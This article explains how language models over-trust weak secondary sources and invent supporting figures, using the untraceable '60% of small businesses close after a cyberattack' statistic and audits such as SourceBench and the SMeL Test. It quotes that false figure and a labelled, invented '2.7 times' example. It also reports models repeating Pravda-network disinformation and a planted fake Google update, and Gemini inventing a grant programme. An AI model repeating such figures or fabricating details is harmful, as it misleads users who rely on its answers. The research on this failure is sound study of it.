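# How language models over-trust weak secondary sources and invent supporting figures

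## What over-trust and fabricated figures are

A large language model is a computer program that produces text using patterns it has learned from a very large body of existing text. People ask these models research questions, such as how many patients a treatment helps or what share of firms survive a fire. The answer is usually fluent prose with numbers in it, often with links to web pages. A reader who wants to rely on the answer has to know where the numbers came from.

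A language model's answer can over-trust a claim or fabricate a figure, and the two are hard to tell apart just by reading the answer. Over-trust means giving a claim more weight than the reliability and independence of its sources justify, as when a model states a number from an advertiser's blog as flatly as it would state one from a census. "Trust" here refers to how the answer treats the claim, not to an attitude inside the model. A supporting figure is a number used as evidence for a claim, such as a percentage, a count or a sum of money. It is fabricated if it appears in none of the material the model read and the model does not reliably know it, even if it happens to be correct.

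### Primary, secondary and weak sources

A primary source is one that first established or recorded a fact, such as a study, dataset, law or official record. A secondary source reports, summarises or interprets other sources. The same document can be either, depending on what a reader uses it for. The transcript of a congressional hearing is a primary source for what a congressman said there. If he quoted a business statistic, the transcript is only a secondary source for that statistic, and may be several steps removed from the original.

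A secondary source can be more reliable than the primary sources it draws on. In a systematic review, for example, researchers search for every study that meets criteria they set in advance, judge how well each was done, and combine the results. Suppose ten studies of equal size estimate the same effect, each with a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 10 percentage points. Averaging them reduces the standard error to 10/√10, or about 3 points, provided the studies are independent and share no bias. The review is therefore usually a better source than any one of the ten. Some primary sources are also weak, such as a firm's survey of forty of its own customers.

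A source is weak if it both gives no traceable evidence for its claim and has had no editorial or expert check. A specialist's blog post that links to her data is not weak, even if it looks informal. A figure with no traceable evidence that nobody has checked is still weakly sourced when it appears on official letterhead.

### How a model produces an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the step again. The text that the model has before it, including the question and any documents, is its context. If *c* is the context at the start and *t*₁ to *tₙ* are the tokens of the answer, then

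P(*t*₁, …, *tₙ* | *c*) = P(*t*₁ | *c*) × P(*t*₂ | *c*, *t*₁) × … × P(*tₙ* | *c*, *t*₁, …, *tₙ*₋₁)

A language model produces numbers the same way it produces words. Suppose it has written "the share of small firms that close is about". If its context includes a page with the figure "60 percent", most of the probability may go to "60". If the context contains nothing relevant, the probability may be spread over 20, 30, 40 and other plausible values, and the model still picks one, perhaps a different one next time. The step itself does not compare the number with a source.

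*Large Language Models as Information Sources* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists this variation among the traits that distinguish models from older information sources. Another trait is that users cannot trace the source of a model's statement unless the product adds a way to do so. The list is based on focus groups with twenty participants on public-health topics, so it describes the technology but does not measure how often it goes wrong.

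In a closed-book answer, the model has only the question and what it learned in training. The usual addition is retrieval, in which software first searches for documents and places their text in the model's context. A reader can then at least open the page a sentence is based on, but the quality of the answer depends partly on which documents the search found.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined this dependence at an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from a vetted collection of about 670 articles and once from the open web. Five experts reviewed answers for quality and separately flagged cited sources they judged unfit. They flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed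 (35%), nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the vetted articles far less often, and only for being out of date. How fluent and on-topic a web answer was did not indicate whether its sources were sound. A flag does not prove that the claim was false or that the answer relied too heavily on the source, and the study covers only one service in one small language. Still, the results are a good reason to score the sources separately from the prose.

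A "deep research" product searches many times before it writes a long report with citations. The model reads the pages each query returns and uses them to choose its next queries. The extra reading helps if the pages are independent, but if they copied from one another, it mostly adds references for the same information.

### A statistic with no traceable origin

The claim that 60% of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack has circulated in the United States since at least 2011, but nobody has produced the study behind it.

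An early use dates from 1 December 2011, when Representative Renee Ellmers issued a statement on a hearing her subcommittee had held that day. She credited the antivirus company Symantec with the finding that small businesses received 40% of targeted attacks, but introduced the closure figure in the next sentence with only "Statistics also show". A subheading in the press release, the House Small Business Committee's *Ellmers Examines Cyber Terrorism Threats to Small Businesses* (2011), attributes the closure figure to the witnesses. None of the four witness quotations printed below it contains the number.

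Representative Chris Collins used the figure to open a hearing in March 2013. According to the official transcript, the House Small Business Committee's *Protecting Small Businesses Against Emerging and Complex Cyber-Attacks* (2013), he attributed it to "a recent report" that he did not name. He then attributed a second statistic to "a recent report", and two more to "the same report". Reporters then attributed the closure figure to different sources. *Cyberattacks could be fatal to small companies, Collins warns* (2013), a press article on the congressman's website, credits it to a 2011 report by Business Insider, and credits a survey of how safe small firms feel to the National Cyber Security Alliance (NCSA), a non-profit that promotes online safety. *Most Small Businesses Don't Recover From Cybercrime*, from Fox Business, attributes both the survey results and the closure figure to a single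 study.

By this time NCSA had put the number in its own infographic. Sjouwerman (2017), in *How A Fake Cybersecurity Statistic Raced Through Washington*, quotes an investigation by the trade news site Nextgov, which found that the infographic credited Symantec but linked to no study. The credit may have been carried over by mistake from Symantec's 40% figure, which Ellmers had placed right beside the other one, but that is a guess that no one has confirmed.

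Luis Aguilar was a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission when he wrote *The Need for Greater Focus on the Cybersecurity Challenges* (Aguilar, 2015). He wrote that by one estimate half of small businesses that suffer a cyberattack go out of business within six months, and he cited testimony that Jane LeClair of the National Cybersecurity Institute had submitted to the House Small Business Committee. He noticed that LeClair gave no citation, so he added a footnote saying that the number "appears to come from a 2012 study" by NCSA and pointed to the infographic. He had made an honest attempt to find the primary source, but his footnote called an infographic a study.

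In May 2017, a Nextgov reporter searched for the research behind the figure and found none. Lawmakers had just cited the figure while debating a bill on cybersecurity guidance for small firms, and the chairman of the House science committee had attributed it to NCSA, as PYMNTS reported in *Analysts Challenge US House Data On SME Cybersecurity* (2017). NCSA's director, Michael Kaiser, who had been a witness at the 2011 hearing, asked the media and policymakers that year to stop using it. In its undated *National Cyber Security Alliance Statement Regarding Incorrect Small Business Statistic*, the National Cybersecurity Alliance describes the number as a third-party statistic from 2011 that did not come from NCSA research and whose origin it cannot verify. It also admits that the figure had appeared in an old infographic on its website.

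People kept repeating the claim that 60% of small businesses fail after a cyberattack. In July 2017 the chairman of the House Small Business Committee cited it again at a hearing, according to Nextgov's *A Fake Cyber Stat Lives On in Congress* (2017). Two years later an executive at the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit that supports victims of identity crime, posted the "half" version online. The organisation's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2021) explains that he had taken it from a senator's news release, which he thought was a safe source, and could not prove it when a former colleague challenged him. In February 2025 the IT company MSInfo Services called the figure "alarming but well-documented" in *Why Do 60% of SMBs Fail After a Cyberattack* (2025). A BaseHost page credits the National Cybersecurity Alliance (formerly NCSA) with supporting a version of the claim. IFA Magazine's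 *Expert debunks SMB cybersecurity myths* also opens with the 60% figure.

Nobody seems to have measured the true rate. The security researcher Adrian Sanabria tried a plausibility check, presented in August 2026 and described in SC Media's *Data breaches don't doom most small businesses, researcher finds* (2026). Verizon's annual report counted 7,152 confirmed breaches at small and medium-sized businesses in the year to October 2025. If 60% of those firms had closed, that one year's breaches would have led to about 4,291 closures. Sanabria found 35 worldwide since 2001. His list depends on closures that left some public trace, and a five-person firm can shut without anyone writing about it, so 35 is a minimum. But that is 1.4 closures a year, and the real number would have to be roughly three thousand times higher for the 60% figure to be right. Sanabria also asserted of the figure's inventors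 that "they made it up", and declined to name them. On this evidence, the number has no known origin and is almost certainly far too high.

### The two failures side by side

Suppose someone asks a model with web search how dangerous a cyberattack is for a small firm, and the search returns the MSInfo page. The two answers below are illustrations written for this comparison, not output from a model.

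> Illustration A: "About 60% of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack."

> Illustration B: "Small businesses without a written response plan are 2.7 times as likely to close after a cyberattack."

Answer A is an example of over-trust. It presents a vendor's claim as established, although the vendor offers no evidence for it. The number does appear on the source page, and if the model adds a link, the link works and the page supports the sentence. A checker who stops there will pass the answer. To find the fault, the checker has to follow the citations from that page back to the vendor's unsupported claim.

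Finding more pages would not help much if they all copied the figure from the same source, which is why the definition includes independence. Suppose a page with the 60% figure is three times as likely to turn up if the figure is roughly right as if it is wrong. Ten pages that each arrived at the figure separately would multiply the odds in its favour by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, while ten pages that copied it from one infographic would multiply them by only about 3. A model that treats the copied pages as independent is over-trusting them, even if every page looks respectable.

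Answer B contains a fabricated figure, unless the model can reliably recall the 2.7 from somewhere else. The number does not appear in the context and can't be traced to a source, and a second run of the same question might give 3.4. A number that the model correctly calculates from figures on the page, as Sanabria calculated his 4,291, may also be missing from the page, but it has a source and is not a fabrication.

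Answers A and B would both be unjustified even if they turned out to be correct. If a proper study reported tomorrow that 60% of firms do close, answer A would be correct, but the model would still have had no good reason for giving it.

Two other errors can produce sentences that look just like these. One is misreading a good source. In its 2021 survey of business owners and leaders, the Identity Theft Resource Center found that 58% reported a data or security breach. If a model turned this into a claim that 58% of breached firms close, the remedy would be closer reading. The other error is recalling a false fact from training. A closed-book model might well answer "60%" because the claim was common in its training data. The sentence would match answer A word for word, but it would not have come from a retrieved page, and unlike the 2.7, the number would already have appeared in human writing.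 Telling these errors apart requires a record of what was in the context, and even that may not be enough, because the same figure may have been in both the training data and a retrieved page.

The question can be answered soundly without a closure rate, by explaining that a 60% figure circulates, that the organisation usually credited with it disowns it, and that one researcher has documented 35 closures in about 25 years, which is no basis for a rate. Declining to give a figure because the evidence is insufficient is called abstention.

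## How weak sources reach the model

A model can over-trust a weak page like MSInfo's only after exposure, which means that a search returned the page and its text was in the context when the model wrote its answer. Adoption occurs when the answer also relies on the page's claim. An answer that mentions the 60% figure but warns that nobody can trace it shows exposure without adoption.

Researchers seldom see exposure directly, because most products display only the pages they cite. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) draws on two earlier audits to warn that displayed citations are not a complete record of what the search returned. Citations do not prove adoption either. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), whose author founded a company that develops software for visibility in AI search, points out that a displayed source may have contributed nothing material to the answer. Most research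 still counts citations. A weak page in such a count very likely reached the model, but others may have reached it without being cited, and researchers must read the answer to learn whether it used the page's claim.

### Writing the query and ranking the pages

The model may answer without searching. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental-health questions, sent 380 requests to each of three models through their developer interfaces (APIs), with search available. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched in 50.3% of requests and Google's gemini-3.5-flash in 88.2%, while Perplexity's Sonar searched every time because it cannot skip the search. The answers gpt-5.4-mini wrote without searching (closed-book answers) still averaged more than 1,300 characters.

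If the model does search, it writes its own queries. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, replayed 651 questions about US home internet through the APIs behind ChatGPT and Gemini, up to 7 October 2026. ChatGPT's API returns the queries and the list of pages found, so this is one of the few studies that observe exposure directly. The study used small models (GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and commercial questions, and Chen and Koudas run the monitoring platform that collected the data. ChatGPT split each question into about four keyword-style queries, which kept 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of the queries and a brand the user had not mentioned to 28%. Between two runs on the same day, the queries overlapped by only 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%.

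Adding the year to a search query should favour fresh pages, such as a blog that can put "2026" in its title every January, over a study that keeps its original date. The measured effect of a page's age is small, however. Chen and Koudas compared pages from the same website and found that a page one standard deviation older than average had 5.1% fewer citations, and this result failed one of their five robustness checks.

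The search software then ranks pages against the queries. A common method turns the query and each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If **q** is the query's vector and **p** the passage's, their similarity is

cos(**q**, **p**) = (**q** · **p**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**p**‖)

which comes close to 1 when the two texts are about the same thing. Whether the passage has any evidence behind it does not enter the formula. Real rankings use other signals as well, and in ChatGPT's lists the correlation between a page's rank and its similarity in meaning was only 0.20. Chen and Koudas could not identify what made up the rest. It was not Google's ranking, since 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries.

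Pages that closely match the question still tend to get more citations. Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website and found that each standard deviation of better fit between a page's best paragraph and the questions came with 15.5% more citations, and a better-fitting title with 14.1% more. The small-business example shows why this can favour the wrong page. MSInfo's post is titled "Why Do 60% of SMBs Fail After a Cyberattack", which is close to what a worried owner would type. The National Cybersecurity Alliance disowned the number under a heading that refers to an "Incorrect Small Business Statistic" and doesn't mention an attack or a closure. Nobody has tested how these two pages rank against each other, but vendors write for people who are searching, and people who publish corrections and datasets often don't.

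An industry now sells advice on being found this way, under the name generative engine optimisation. It recommends question-and-answer blocks, summary boxes, author boxes and machine-readable labels. When Chen and Koudas compared pages across websites, those with a question-and-answer block got 18.1% more citations. Within the same website, they got 3.4% fewer, a difference that chance could explain. The blocks are more common on sites that earn citations for other reasons. Most of the advertised tricks therefore seem not to work. The exception is a title and a paragraph that answer the question using its own wording, which a university can write about its own study, but an advertiser can also write without having a study.

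### What the search can open

Primary sources face barriers that a free blog doesn't. A study may be behind a paywall while a press summary of it is open to anyone. A statistical database may show a figure only after a visitor fills in a form, so search engines have no page with that figure to index. A law or an official report may exist only as a PDF, and converting it to text can scramble its tables. These barriers plausibly affect what text reaches models, but the evidence that they do is patchy.

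The evidence is strongest for publishers that block AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages), but even that evidence is second-hand. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research reporting that reputable news sites block these crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. A search that respects the blocks therefore has a less reliable pool of news to draw on than a human reader does.

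The evidence suggests that AI search products don't avoid PDFs. Allaham and Diakopoulos found PDFs among the pages that these products cited. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared the sources of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, with ordinary results for medical questions. Pages that the researchers had to read as plain text, a group that includes PDFs, made up 15.7% of the readable pages that the Overviews cited and 16.2% of the readable ordinary results. The gap would probably be wider if the Overviews avoided PDFs, though the group also contains other kinds of page. Plain text has no links or marked reference headings, so the study's automated scoring gave all these pages zero for attribution, including any with a full bibliography. A model reading the same plain text might miss the same cues.

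Models also sometimes cite weak sources when better ones are available. In the Icelandic study of questions about the European Union, Einarsson and colleagues sorted 77 written comments on web sources that reviewers had flagged. In fifteen comments, reviewers complained that the answer cited a secondary report when a primary source was available. In those cases, either the search missed the primary source or the model didn't use it. In two others, reviewers objected that the cited page was behind a paywall or otherwise inaccessible. None of these studies counted how often a database held the answer.

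### Which pages the answer cites

Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three, and that its search had returned every page it cited. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Position alone explains part of this difference. When the researchers rotated eight real sources through every place in the list, ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers if it came first and 43% if it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

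At equal rank, the selection did favour original sources. A company's own page had 1.71 times the odds of being cited, and a Reddit thread had 0.30 times. This helps with a question about the price of a broadband plan, because the provider is the primary source, but the provider also has the most to gain from the answer to a question about how reliable its service is.

Some of the pages that language models cite are themselves AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four products and ran the cited pages through a detector of machine-written text. It marked about 16% of the pages they could read as AI-generated, with Copilot highest at 27.8% and ChatGPT lowest at 7.3%. The true share is probably higher, since the detector missed about three in ten articles from sites that journalists had already identified as publishing such text.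 An AI-generated page is not necessarily a weak source, but if nobody checked it, its details may be fabricated.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, tried to score the quality of cited pages directly. They put 100 questions to twelve systems, covering shopping, multi-step facts, fact-checking, debates and everyday queries from Quora, and collected 3,996 sources. Each page received a score from 1 to 5 on eight measures:

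- relevance to the question
- factual accuracy, meaning claims that a reader can verify, preferably through citations to primary sources
- neutrality of tone
- freshness
- openness about who owns the site
- a named author with checkable credentials
- the reputation of the domain
- a clear layout without intrusive advertising

The first three measures count 1.5 times as much as the others in the overall score, which has a maximum of 100.

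| System | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Domain reputation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.92 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 89.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.33 | 4.51 | 4.33 | 83.4 |
| Gensee (search tool) | 4.44 | 4.43 | 4.10 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.24 | 4.21 | 4.18 | 81.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.21 | 4.22 | 4.08 | 81.3 |
| Exa (search tool) | 3.65 | 4.12 | 4.24 | 80.1 |
| Google Search | 3.95 | 4.22 | 4.23 | 79.9 |
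| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.63 | 4.13 | 3.99 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.63 | 4.10 | 3.96 | 79.0 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 3.69 | 4.08 | 4.18 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.52 | 4.00 | 4.06 | 78.3 |
| Tavily (search tool) | 3.55 | 4.07 | 4.16 | 78.3 |

GPT-5 came first overall but only sixth for relevance. Gensee found the most relevant pages, but their domains had middling reputations, so the most relevant page is evidently not always the best evidence. The ranking below GPT-5 means less because the other eleven systems lie within about five points of each other and a language model did the scoring, guided by examples from 45 pages graded by two graduate students. Its average error on a single measure ranged from 0.37 points for factual accuracy to 0.91 for freshness. One author also works for the company behind Gensee. For the language models, the benchmark covers only pages cited in the final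 answer, so it misses any weak sources they read but did not cite. It also does not test whether the models accept claims from weak sources.

### Better search, better instructions or a closed collection

DeepSeek's models have no built-in search, so Jin and colleagues could change the search tool and the model independently. They tested two versions of DeepSeek-3.2, one that reasons before it answers and one that does not, with both Gensee and Tavily, respectively the best and worst search tools in the main test. The non-reasoning version scored 70.1 for source quality with Tavily and 76.0 with Gensee. The reasoning version scored 75.8 with Tavily and 74.1 with Gensee. The non-reasoning version with Gensee scored highest, and the researchers conclude that good search can replace reasoning and even outperform it.

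That conclusion is too strong. The winning margin is 0.17 points, and it depends on how the eight scores are combined. Under the formula from the main test, the order reverses: the non-reasoning model with Gensee gets 85.4 and the reasoning model with Tavily gets 85.6. Under either formula, the non-reasoning model gained about six points when it moved from Tavily to Gensee. The reasoning model gained nothing from the same change. A detailed trace of one shopping question suggests why. Tavily returned pages that each dealt with a single requirement for a laptop. The non-reasoning model used them anyway, while the reasoning model detected the mismatch and searched again. Apparently, either a better search tool or a model that checks its results can improve the sources, but using both may not produce the sum of the two gains.

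Telling the model where to look is easier than replacing the search tool, but much less effective. The Icelandic service already instructed Gemini to prefer reputable and primary sources, avoid blogs and opinion columns, and favour a list of trusted domains. Einarsson and colleagues ran their 287 questions with and without that list. With it, the share of citations that went to listed domains rose from 12% to 21%. About four in five still went to unlisted pages, though some unlisted pages can be good sources. Other details of the set-up seem to have mattered more. In the service's own answers, the model never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the experiment, which used the same model and nearly the same prompt but a different output format and slightly different dates, it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it.

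Restricting the model to a closed collection of vetted articles keeps out weak pages but reduces coverage. Reviewers judged that 91.5% of the web-search answers addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of those drawn from the vetted collection, which dates from 2011 to 2013. When the collection had nothing on a topic, the model usually said so. Among the answers that did address the question, Einarsson and colleagues found no significant difference in factual accuracy (89% for the collection and 85% for the web). Reviewers would have published 87% of these answers from the collection after minor edits, compared with 72% of those from the web. The comparison is only suggestive because it covers a different set of questions for each method.

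The 110 flags on web sources amounted to about 10% of the web citations in the reviewed answers, and 87 were for untrustworthiness. The "experts" were five social science students with a background in European affairs, and usually only one of them saw a given answer. The researchers also work at the university that runs the service, although the web-search results were unfavorable to it. The flags apply to the pages the answers cited, so they measure exposure to weak sources.

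### From exposure to adoption

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) measured both stages. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, covering health, climate, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local affairs. They worded each claim six ways, three as a user checking the claim and three as a user who believed it. They judged the cited sources by their ratings on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets. Perplexity did best, with 86.3% of its rated sources credible and 0.7% not credible. GPT-5 had the lowest credible share, at 71.4%, and GPT-4o had the highest non-credible share, at 2.3%.

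The researchers measured adoption by splitting every answer into single factual statements and having a language model judge whether the cited pages supported each one. Non-credible pages supported 1.4% of GPT-5's statements and 0.1% of Perplexity's. Exposure was much more common, with 15% of GPT-5's conversations citing at least one disinformation site. Qwen Chat rarely cited a non-credible page, but in the answers where it did, such pages supported about 60% of the factual statements.

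These low rates may overstate or understate the problem. A statement that a bad page supports may still be true, or may have come from somewhere else. But Vykopal and colleagues excluded unrated domains from their credibility rates, and an obscure vendor's blog is likely to have no rating. Their figures therefore describe known disinformation outlets much better than weak sources in general. The study also tested the assistants as they were in late 2025. In 58 of its 600 conversations, GPT-5 switched to a slower "thinking" mode, and the credible share of its sources was then 85.8% instead of 69.8%. Because the system controlled when to switch, easier topics may account for some of the difference.

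*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, followed one group of weak sources, the Pravda network, through both stages. The network consists of nearly 300 pro-Kremlin sites that present themselves as news outlets. In April 2025 the researchers collected 416 answers from four chatbots to prompts built on Russian disinformation. The answers cited the network in 34 cases (8%) and repeated a false claim in 21 (5%), but only four (1%) used a Pravda link to support the falsehood. Most of the other answers that cited the network included a caution about the claim, though about a third of them presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

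Nearly all the Pravda citations came from prompts about obscure details that reputable outlets had not covered. The study attributes them to data voids, topics on which a search finds little except poor material, and finds little evidence that the network deliberately trained chatbots to trust it. The study was responding to a March 2025 report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks misinformation. NewsGuard had found chatbots repeating the network's claims in 33% of answers. The study criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false.

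In late April 2026, NewsGuard tested the free version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, on ten pro-Kremlin and ten pro-Iranian false claims (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026, *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*). Testers put each claim into three prompts: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious request from someone who wanted to spread it. Claude repeated the pro-Kremlin claims in response to 3 of the 20 neutral and leading prompts (15%) and 2 of the 10 malicious ones. It cited three Pravda sites and the Russian state outlet RT. It repeated the pro-Iranian claims in response to 4 of the 20 neutral and leading prompts and none of the 10 malicious ones.

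In one answer, Claude confirmed the false claim that 450 Ukrainians die each month trying to cross the river Tisza into Hungary. It linked to a Pravda site that carried the claim and to an RT article that reported 45 deaths. Claude also cited a Pravda site, not the French magazine *Le Point*, for the false claim that the magazine had reported 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers deserting in France. *Le Point* is the primary source for what it has published, but it had no reason to publish a page about an article it never ran.

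Marchl and colleagues counted answers that repeated a claim, but they do not report how often Claude retrieved a Pravda page and rejected it. They call the 15% a sharp rise from 4% in seven earlier audits, but it represents only three answers out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 36%. The claims came from NewsGuard's proprietary database, so outsiders cannot easily check how typical they are. Anthropic asked about the method and had not replied to the findings when NewsGuard published. The audit is good evidence that Claude repeated such claims in the spring of 2026, but it is poor evidence of how often it did so.

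A second case, unrelated to propaganda, comes from Lily Ray, who works in search engine optimisation (SEO). She asked Perplexity for recent news in her field, and it described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" from Google that did not exist. She writes in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026) that both of Perplexity's citations led to posts on SEO agencies' blogs that she judged to be AI-written. ChatGPT and Google's own AI search later described the update as real too. Ray's theory is that one generated article invented the detail and automated sites copied it, in which case both citations would trace back to a single source. Again, there was no page from the primary source to compete with the blogs, because Google had no update to announce.

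Ray's account rests on her own screenshots and her judgement of which posts a machine wrote, and she sells expertise in a field cluttered with such posts. Her planted test is stronger evidence, because she knew where the falsehood began. In January 2026 she published a post on her own blog about an invented Google update, which she said the company had approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours Google's AI Overviews repeated it as fact, although hers was the only site making the claim. ChatGPT's answer also included the story, but noted that the announcement did not match Google's formal communications.

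## Whether models act on what they know about a source

A model that repeats a weak page's claim may not have recognised that the page was weak, or it may have recognised this and used the claim anyway. ChatGPT seems to have used a doubtful claim anyway when it repeated Lily Ray's invented Google update. The right fix depends on which of these happened, because a list of bad sources won't help a model that can already identify them. In this section, saying that a model "knows" one source is better than another means only that it answers correctly when asked.

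*The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy Test; Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) tests whether models act on this knowledge. It covers models available in early 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody seems to have published scores for newer ones.

### How the SMeL Test works

Ahdritz and Kleiman invented 600 subjects: 200 US government agencies, 200 crimes and 200 natural disasters. None of them exists, so a model cannot have learned about them in training and has to rely on the documents in its context. For each subject they fixed one number, such as an agency's annual budget or a disaster's death toll. GPT-4o then wrote documents containing that number in the style of seven sources, listed here roughly from most to least trustworthy:

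- Encyclopaedia Britannica
- the New York Times
- Wikipedia
- Reddit, a moderated forum
- 4chan, an anonymous and unmoderated forum
- fanfiction.net, a site for amateur stories
- "Unknown", a rambling, conspiratorial text with no named author or publisher

The model receives one or two of these documents mixed with irrelevant web pages (fifteen in the simplest task). Every document has a web address for its supposed source. The prompt includes an instruction to evaluate the quality of the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

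In the simplest task, only one untrustworthy document answers the question, and the model should reply "I don't know". In another, a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different numbers, and the model should report the reliable document's number. In the last, the model writes a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document that contain different facts, and should leave out anything found only in the unreliable one.

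The table gives the percentage of answers that failed each task. The ranges cover the different weak sources and, where there was also a reliable source, the different pairings of the two.

| Model | One weak source | Two sources in conflict | Summary with Reddit | Summary with another weak source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.2–100 | 1.3–27.7 | 60.8–86.7 | 40.7–56.2 |
| o4-mini | 95.8–99.7 | 1.3–7.2 | 68.2–78.8 | 23.7–41.5 |
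| o3-mini | 98.2–99.7 | 1.3–7.7 | 61.2–77.8 | 14.0–43.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3–71.3 | 2.7–29.3 | 57.3–67.3 | 4.7–24.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3–99.8 | 10.2–33.8 | 60.2–79.3 | 19.7–45.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.2–99.8 | 7.3–34.0 | 83.0–91.3 | 32.0–84.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 13.2–40.3 | 88.5–90.7 | 52.0–69.3 |

### One weak source and no alternative

When the only relevant document was weak, o3 almost always repeated the document's number. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it still repeated the number in 37.3% of cases when the source was 4chan, 46.7% when it was unattributed and 71.3% when it was fan fiction.

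The task is less clear-cut than these scores suggest. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe their instruction as telling the model to ignore any source that is not unambiguously trustworthy, but in the prompt they print, they only tell it to discard "those that are less trustworthy". A model with one relevant document has nothing to compare it with. They also ask for "nothing but the answer", so the model can't write what a careful person might, that a 4chan post gives the budget as $9.5 billion and no better source is available. Some models may have treated the question as a reading exercise.

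That excuse works better for 4chan than for fan fiction, where the number is part of a story. The situation also arises in practice, as with the Pravda network's claims and Ray's invented update. A model that answers from whatever is in its context is likely to fail in those cases.

### A reliable source beside a weak one

Most models did much better when they could choose between a reliable source and an unreliable one. In one example, a Britannica-style entry gives a disability institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a fan-fiction story about a mother seeking care for her son gives it as $9.5 billion. In eleven of the twelve pairings of a reliable and an unreliable source, o3 failed in 8% of cases or fewer. In the other, which paired Wikipedia with unattributed text, it failed in 27.7%. Ahdritz and Kleiman don't explain this result, and o4-mini failed in only 3.2% of cases on the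 same pairing, so it may be specific to o3 or due to a fault in the run.

Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude from the contrast between the two tasks that models detect differences in source quality but have trouble not copying the text in front of them. Larger models did not reliably do better. When Britannica contradicted fan fiction, Llama 3.3 70B failed in 33.0% of cases and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 25.5%. The cheap o3-mini beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in ten of the twelve pairings.

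The failure rates overstate how often models followed the weak source, because the scoring counts "I don't know" as a failure. A second version of the test, which used real news, shows that this matters most for Gemini. Ahdritz and Kleiman collected 413 pairs of articles, mostly from 2016 and 2017. Each pair matched a Reuters report with an article on the same topic from a site that Wikipedia or the fact-checker Politifact had marked as unreliable. They had a model insert a trivial invented detail into both articles, such as the colour of a politician's shirt, with a different value in each.

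Models generally did worse on the news pairs than on the synthetic documents. Llama 3.3 70B failed in 43.1% of the news cases, compared with an average of 32.3% on the synthetic documents. GPT-4o's rate rose from 20.3% to 28.8%, and Gemini's from 9.3% to 24.0%. But Gemini answered "I don't know" in 22% of the news cases, so it reported the unreliable site's detail in at most about 2%. Asked to explain one of these abstentions, it wrote that two documents disagreed about Colin Powell's shirt, that they "do not look equally trustworthy" and that Reuters was the better one. Gemini still gave the weaker source enough weight to withhold an answer, even though it rated Reuters higher.

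Using real articles only partly addresses the objection that GPT-4o cannot perfectly imitate Britannica or 4chan, because a model still wrote the sentence that decides each case. Ahdritz and Kleiman also report that models sometimes suspected the information was fictional, which may have changed how they treated it. No task had more than two relevant documents, while ChatGPT's search returns many more. The additional pages might outweigh a weak source or repeat it.

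### A warning that did not last

In the summary task, o3 used a fact from 4chan, fan fiction or unattributed text in 41% to 56% of its summaries. Every model used facts from Reddit more often. This is harder to call a failure, because a moderated forum may well be right and the other document did not contradict it. The models all preferred Reddit to the other weak sources, and *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tests other such rankings among newspapers, governments and social media.

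Ahdritz and Kleiman write that reasoning models, which produce intermediate text (a reasoning trace) before they answer, do much better on all three tasks. Their tables support this when two sources conflict, but o3 is an exception on the other two tasks. It did no better than GPT-4o with a single weak source, and it did worse in eleven of the twelve summary pairings. Another language model judged the summaries, which adds some uncertainty to all these rates.

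In one of its failures, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a Wikipedia-style article and a fan-fiction story about the same invented agency, and only the story mentioned a grant programme. Early in its trace, Gemini described the story as "creative writing, not a factual source". It decided to use the story only to illustrate activities such as grant programmes, and only "if corroborated elsewhere". Nothing else in its context corroborated them, but its draft said that the agency "may also administer programs, such as grants" for projects like flood defences. The finished summary named "a Climate Resilience Grant Program".

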